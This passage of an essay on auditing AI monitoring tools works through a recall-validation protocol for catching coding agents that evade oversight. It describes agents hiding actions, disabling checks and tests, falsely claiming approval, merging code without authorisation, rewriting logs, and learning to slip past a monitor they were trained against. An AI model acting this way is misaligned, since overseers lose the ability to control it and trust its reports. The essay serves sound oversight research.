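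The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It expects developers of the most capable models to have independent outsiders evaluate them, with some exceptions, and to meet general standards of scientific rigour, but it sets no figure for recall. The AI Act calls for audits of quality management. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) find in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that the Act gives little guidance on where in a system these audits should take place, who should carry them out or what they should assess.

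### What the proposals add

Davis and colleagues looked to aerospace for a model. Audits there have independent auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence gathered at the same level as the fault, so that a fault in a whole system calls for a test of the whole system. By that last condition, an auditor should measure the recall of the logging, the tool and the human reviewers together. AI auditing has some way to go. Of the 58 publications on auditing whole AI systems that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 65.5% proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. (Their search ended in November 2024, so newer work may look better.)

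Other proposals concern the auditor more than the measurement. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outsiders who work inside AI companies. The signers want evaluators to keep full editorial control, refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and be open about their methods and access. These conditions would make an honest result more likely, but an independent auditor could still report precision as accuracy.

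The proposal closest to recall testing comes from the evaluation group Apollo Research. A developer makes specific claims about its monitoring, and outsiders test them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) suggests six claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of AI agents and that they would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control. The detection claim is about recall, and the coverage claim is about the records that a recall figure leaves out.

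### Using a tool as evidence of compliance

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes a formal legal role for audit tools. O'Keefe and Frazier usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect software to take over much of the compliance work, such as running evaluations, watching for incidents and writing reports. They suggest that if a firm properly uses an approved tool, regulators might inspect it less often or presume that it complied unless someone proves otherwise. The strongest version of the proposal would treat use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits.

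The proposed protection comes with sensible conditions. A firm would lose it if it gave the audit tool incomplete or misleading information or manipulated the tool to get a favourable result. Regulators would need to be confident that the tool achieves its purpose in real use, and ideally several vendors would compete to supply it.

O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a law restricting the export of AI models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect only once a tool could identify the models it covered, for at most $10,000 per model and with false negative and false positive rates of at most 1%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how hard such a standard would be to verify.

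A false negative rate of 1% means a recall of 99%. Showing that with 95% confidence would require a test in which the tool recognised 299 dangerous models out of 299 (0.99^299 is just under 0.05). There may not be 299 such models in the world, and human experts would currently have to establish that each one was dangerous first. False positives could also be a problem. If 5 of 1,000 models were dangerous, a tool that just met the standard would correctly identify about 5 and wrongly flag about 10.

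Conclusive protection also seems unwise, because a firm that nobody can sue has less reason to look for its tool's misses. A presumption that others can rebut is safer, especially if a firm has to validate its own use of the tool to qualify. Validation would also be one way to check O'Keefe and Frazier's condition that the firm used the tool properly.

### The steps of a protocol

No published standard seems to apply the courts' sampling methods to AI audit tools, but most of the parts needed for one exist. The table shows which parts come from a source and which are inferences that nobody has yet tested in an AI audit.

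| Step | Taken from | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Define the misconduct and the unit | Dubois and colleagues, on defining what a scanner looks for | A written rule for what counts as one case |
| Freeze the tool | Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, on valid tests | Freezing the instructions for human reviewers too |
| Account for missing records | The coverage claim from monika_j and Hobbhahn; METR's check against a message board | Comparing transcripts with billing records |
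| Sample every pile blind | The Broiler Chicken order; a fourth pile from Grossman and Cormack | Applying both to agent transcripts |
| Add planted cases | AuditBench and similar tests | Hiding them among a lab's real transcripts |
| Report intervals and slices | Webber; Guha and colleagues | Publishing the piles as shares of the total |
| Judge how grave the misses are | The Broiler Chicken order | A rule, fixed beforehand, for when misses require repairs |
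| Set triggers for retesting | Dubois and colleagues; quarterly retests mentioned by Desai | Retesting when a lab trains an agent against the tool |

### Setting up an audit

Suppose a lab's coding agents ran 64,000 sessions between July and September, and the lab wants to know how well its audit tool catches agents that evade oversight. The unit of review is one session, which counts as evasion if the agent hid an action from whoever was monitoring it, switched off a check without permission, or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved its work. A session with five such acts counts once. The auditor also decides in advance that any interference with logs or monitors is grave.

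In this example about 2% of sessions contain misconduct, which is realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. These cases included agents that merged code without authorisation and disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't.

The lab then freezes the tool, including its underlying model, instructions and cut-off for flagging. It also freezes the guidance that staff follow when they confirm or dismiss a flag, because looser guidance would change recall, just as a new model would. The frozen version has to be the one that searched these sessions, because otherwise the result would apply to a tool the lab didn't use.

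Next, the auditor looks for sessions that the tool never searched. Billing records show 64,000 sessions, but only 60,000 have transcripts. The lab also saved money by not running the tool on 12,000 very short sessions. The auditor can sample the short sessions like any others, but not the 4,000 without transcripts, and so has to report those separately and find out why the transcripts are missing.

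### Reading the samples

The tool flagged 1,500 of the remaining 48,000 sessions. Staff confirmed misconduct in 900 of these and dismissed the other 600. The auditor draws a random sample from each of the four piles and has people label the transcripts blind, as in the Broiler Chicken test.

| Pile | Sessions | Sample | Misconduct in sample | Estimated misconduct in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and confirmed | 900 | 200 | 180 | 810 |
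| Flagged and dismissed | 600 | 200 | 30 | 90 |
| Searched, not flagged | 46,500 | 2,000 | 12 | 279 |
| Never searched | 12,000 | 600 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 60,000 | 3,000 | 223 | 1,199 |

Estimated recall is 810 ÷ 1,199, or 68%. If the lab had trusted its staff's labels and sampled only the unflagged pile, it would have reported 900 ÷ 1,179, or 76%.

Webber's method gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 76%. Most of that width comes from the 12 misses in the unflagged sample, each of which represents about 23 sessions. Halving the uncertainty for the unflagged sessions would require reading another 6,000 transcripts, or about 2,000 hours of work at 20 minutes each.

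A second reader should make a blind check of all 13 misses from the last two piles. If 4 of the 12 unflagged misses turned out to be innocent, estimated recall would rise to 73%.

The 68% recall figure applies only to sessions with transcripts. If the 4,000 missing sessions had the same rate of misconduct as the recorded ones, they would contain about 80 more cases, and recall would be 63%. But an agent that switches off its own log may leave no transcript, so the rate in the missing sessions could be much higher. If it were ten times as high, they would contain about 800 cases, and recall would be 41%. The auditor can't tell which figure is closer to the true recall, and a report that gave only the 68% would hide this uncertainty.

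The auditor should also sort the misses into groups chosen before reading began, such as by type of task or length of transcript. Suppose 8 of the 12 unflagged misses come from very long transcripts, which make up a tenth of the pile. If length made no difference, probably only one or two would. Eight is strong evidence that the tool is worse at catching problems in long transcripts, even though 12 misses are far too few to estimate recall precisely at each length.

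### Adding planted cases

Grave misconduct is too rare for these samples to measure well. Suppose 10 of the 180 real cases in the confirmed sample were grave, as were three of the 12 unflagged misses, and the other two piles' samples contained no grave cases. That implies about 45 grave cases in the confirmed pile and about 70 in the unflagged pile, so estimated recall for grave cases is 45 ÷ 115, or 39%. But because the unflagged estimate rests on only three cases, that pile could contain from 14 to about 200 grave cases, and recall could be between 18% and 76%.

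Planted cases can help estimate recall. For example, before the search, people who didn't build the tool might hide 40 invented sessions among the real ones, each showing a different way of interfering with logs or monitors. If the tool flags 24 of them and staff confirm 22 of those, recall on the planted cases is 55% (95% interval 38% to 71%).

The interval from the planted sessions is narrower, but it measures how the tool handles tricks that people thought of, while the three real misses show what it overlooked in practice. The auditor should report the two results separately and leave the planted sessions out of the main calculation. Adding the 40 grave sessions would make the overall recall figure depend partly on how many sessions someone chose to plant.

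The readers need testing as well. The auditor can add 30 planted sessions to the 3,000 transcripts and count how many the readers notice. If they notice 27, they probably also overlook some real misconduct. This wouldn't affect the recall estimate if they overlooked the same share in every pile, because the estimates of found and missed cases would be too low by the same proportion. However, the cases the tool missed are probably harder to spot. If readers recognised every case in the flagged piles but only 70% in the other two, true recall would be 61% instead of 68%.

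### Deciding whether the tool passed

The Broiler Chicken order treats recall as one consideration among several and leaves the rest to discussion between the parties. A lab that audits itself has no opposing party, so it should write down in advance which results would make it act. For example, it might decide to repair the tool if the lower end of the confidence interval for recall falls below 50%, or if the readers find any serious case of a kind the tool has never caught.

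The lower end is 57%, so the tool passes the first test. Suppose one of the three grave misses involves an agent that rewrote its log after the session ended, and the tool has never flagged anything like it. The tool then fails the second test, and the lab has to fix it and search the quarter's sessions again. A manager who saw only the 68% average might have decided that no repair was needed.

The 50% figure is arbitrary, and other labs could reasonably choose a stricter one, but every lab should choose its figure before seeing the results. If the tool fails, the lab needs fresh transcripts to test the repaired version, and it should report both rounds of testing.

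### When to test again

A validation should expire when something it depended on changes, such as the model behind the tool, the model behind the agents, or the kind of work the agents do. It should also expire if a serious case that the tool missed comes to light another way, such as through a customer complaint. A time limit is sensible even if none of these happens. Desai mentions a new service with quarterly retests from AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents.

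When only the tool has changed, a retest can take little work, because the lab can run the new version on the 3,000 transcripts that people have already labelled, provided the developers haven't seen the labels. To test the tool on a new agent, the lab needs new transcripts.

Training an agent against the tool should also trigger a retest. Suppose the lab trains its agents with a penalty whenever the tool flags them, and the next quarter's flags fall from 1,500 to 500. Misconduct may have fallen by two-thirds, or the agents may have learned to misbehave in ways that the tool doesn't detect. The drop in flags is consistent with both explanations, but a fresh sample of unflagged sessions can be used to tell them apart. O'Keefe and Frazier raise a related danger, that someone could use their hypothetical pathogen test as a training signal to build a more dangerous model.

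### Who draws the sample and who labels it

The lab, a hired auditor or a regulator could do either job. The lab shouldn't draw its own sample, because it could leave out awkward sessions without anyone knowing. It can instead give the auditor a complete list of session numbers, which it must commit to before it knows which sessions the auditor will choose. The auditor checks the list against the billing records, then picks the sample at random.

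Labelling is harder to assign. The lab's staff know things that an outsider doesn't, such as whether an agent had permission to switch off a particular test. But a small bias in their labels could greatly distort the recall estimate. If a lenient reader dismissed 8 of the 12 unflagged misses as harmless, changing fewer than 0.3% of the 3,000 labels, estimated recall would rise from 68% to 80%.

A regulator has no product to sell. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already read transcripts from their own tests, so they have the skill, but reading 3,000 transcripts a quarter for each of several companies would take a large staff. The American accord is also voluntary and gives no regulator the power to demand the transcripts.

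A hired auditor should probably do most of the labelling. The lab's experts can help with questions of fact, such as what permissions an agent had, without learning which pile the session came from. A regulator, or a second auditor if no regulator has the power, could then relabel about 100 of the transcripts, including every apparent miss, in only about 33 hours.

Auditors still have a reason to please the companies that hire them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company wants from the outside evaluators it works with, including that they hold no equity in it. The AI Evaluator Forum's ban on payment for favourable findings also helps, but an auditor on a flat fee still hopes for next year's contract. A second reader from another organisation would make leniency easier to detect, whatever its cause.

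### What the auditor, the regulator and the public should see

Litigants and merger regulators get very different levels of access, and access will probably vary across AI audits too. A reasonable division follows.

| | Auditor | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, intervals and sample counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of sessions without transcripts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grave misses | Full transcripts | Full description | Short summary |
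| Other sampled transcripts | Yes | A sample to relabel | No |
| The tool's instructions | Yes | On request | No |
| Current planted cases | Yes | Sealed copy | No |

The statistics seem safe to publish. If a lab regards the number of sessions its agents run as a trade secret, it can publish each pile's size as a share of the total. Recall depends only on the relative sizes of the piles, so outsiders could still repeat the calculation.

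There are better reasons for keeping the transcripts private. They may contain unreleased code and, if the audit covers customers' sessions, personal information that is hard to remove completely. Anthropic argues that some safety evidence is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it should give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish reasoned conclusions. In October 2026, it began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

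This arrangement depends on the evaluator being free to publish. Earlier that year, METR staff reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they saw only that internal report, and that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they didn't change their conclusions.

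That is reassuring about this review, and its frank statement of terms is a good model for others. But readers usually don't learn about a review that a company vetoes. If labs vetoed the reviews that found problems, the public would see only the favourable ones. The right to veto is therefore a problem even if most companies never use it. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

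Giving the results only to a regulator has a similar weakness, since outsiders can't tell whether the regulator asked the right questions. In September 2026, a group of organisations asked the Trump administration to publish its framework for reviewing AI models. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the public must be able to oversee the government's review as well as the companies.

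Planted cases need the most secrecy. If the lab's developers see them, they can tune the tool to catch those 40 sessions. If the auditor publishes them, they may end up in the training data of future models, where agents could learn to recognise the tests and tools could memorise the answers. A future agent could memorise AuditBench's public list in the same way. But permanent secrecy would prevent anyone from checking whether the planted cases were too easy. One solution is to replace them each quarter and publish the old set once nobody plans to use it again.

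### Cost and false assurance

Reading 3,000 transcripts at 20 minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $150,000 a quarter, not counting second readings or the work of inventing planted cases. A leading AI company can easily afford this. It could cost a small developer more than the tool itself, and Desai warns that expensive audits could exclude such firms.

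Having few sessions wouldn't help a small firm much, because the width of the interval depends mainly on how many missed cases the sample contains. The firm would do better to accept a less precise estimate. O'Keefe and Frazier's price limit of $10,000 would buy about 200 readings at the same rate. In the example above, finding no misconduct in 200 unflagged sessions would still be consistent with up to about 700 missed cases. But if the tool had missed misconduct in 5% of the unflagged sessions, a random sample of 200 would contain about 10 of those cases, so the readings would probably expose the problem.

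O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to make most compliance work cheaper, but they accept that some tasks need people. AI can certainly help sort transcripts and check arithmetic. Producing the reference labels still seems to need people for now, at least when the alternative is a model that shares the tool's blind spots.

An audit can leave people with more confidence than it justifies. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. The group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. For instance, a company could commission an audit of a narrow question and advertise the result as proof that its models are safe.

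Recall testing doesn't prevent this. The invented audit covers one kind of misconduct, in one quarter, in sessions that left a transcript. It doesn't test what the agents would do if someone asked them to help with a cyberattack. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing as separate methods, each with its own shortcomings, and a recall figure for monitoring applies only to monitoring. The auditor should therefore state the scope in the first sentence and the share of sessions with no transcript in the second.

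The risk of false assurance doesn't justify skipping the test. Companies will report clean audits anyway, and a clean result with no recall figure is more likely to mislead readers than one that is published with the fact that the tool missed about a third of the known kind of misconduct.

### Models that change during the audit

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems that evolve faster than the methods for evaluating them. A lab that replaces its agents' model every six weeks would be reading July's transcripts in October, after it had retired the agents that produced them.

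Instead of reading 3,000 transcripts at the end of the quarter, the auditor could read a random sample of about 230 each week, including about 150 from the unflagged pile. In an ordinary week, the 150 would contain about one miss, which is too few to estimate recall. But if a new model raised the share of unflagged transcripts containing misconduct from 0.6% to 6%, the auditor could expect about nine misses in the first week. At the end of the quarter, the combined weekly samples would give roughly the same recall estimate as a single quarterly sample, and the auditor could also report each model's sessions separately.

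This takes no extra reading. To avoid the bias from repeated tests that Lewis and colleagues found in document review, the weekly samples should serve only to raise an alarm, and the tool should pass only on the full quarter's results.

### Certifying a tool or validating each use

Certification could save much of this effort if a trusted body tested each tool once and labs bought one that had passed. Grossman and Cormack wrote in 2020 that a recognised body would do this for legal search tools "in a perfect world", but that none had taken it on. They imagined certified protocols for validation as well as certified tools, so that a lawyer could choose a good tool and then confirm that it had worked.

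Relying on the certificate alone is a problem because recall depends on what the tool searches. Suppose a tool finds 90% of the misconduct in short transcripts and 30% in long ones. If the certifying body uses a collection in which 10% of the misconduct is in long transcripts, the tool scores 84%. A lab whose agents work for days at a time might have 60% of its misconduct in long transcripts. The same tool would then find only 54% of the lab's misconduct, even though the certificate was accurate.

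Certification is more useful for rejecting bad tools. A tool that finds only a fifth of the planted behaviours on a fair benchmark probably isn't worth validating anywhere, and a shared test means each lab doesn't have to discover this separately. A certifying body can also build a larger set of planted cases than one lab can, and keep them secret more easily.

A certificate should probably be necessary but not sufficient for the kind of legal protection O'Keefe and Frazier propose. A firm would choose a certified tool, validate it on its own records, and keep the presumption of compliance only until a trigger for retesting occurred. Small firms could qualify with a few hundred readings and a correspondingly weaker presumption. Unrepaired grave misses in a firm's own sample would be enough to rebut the presumption, however well the tool had done on the benchmark.
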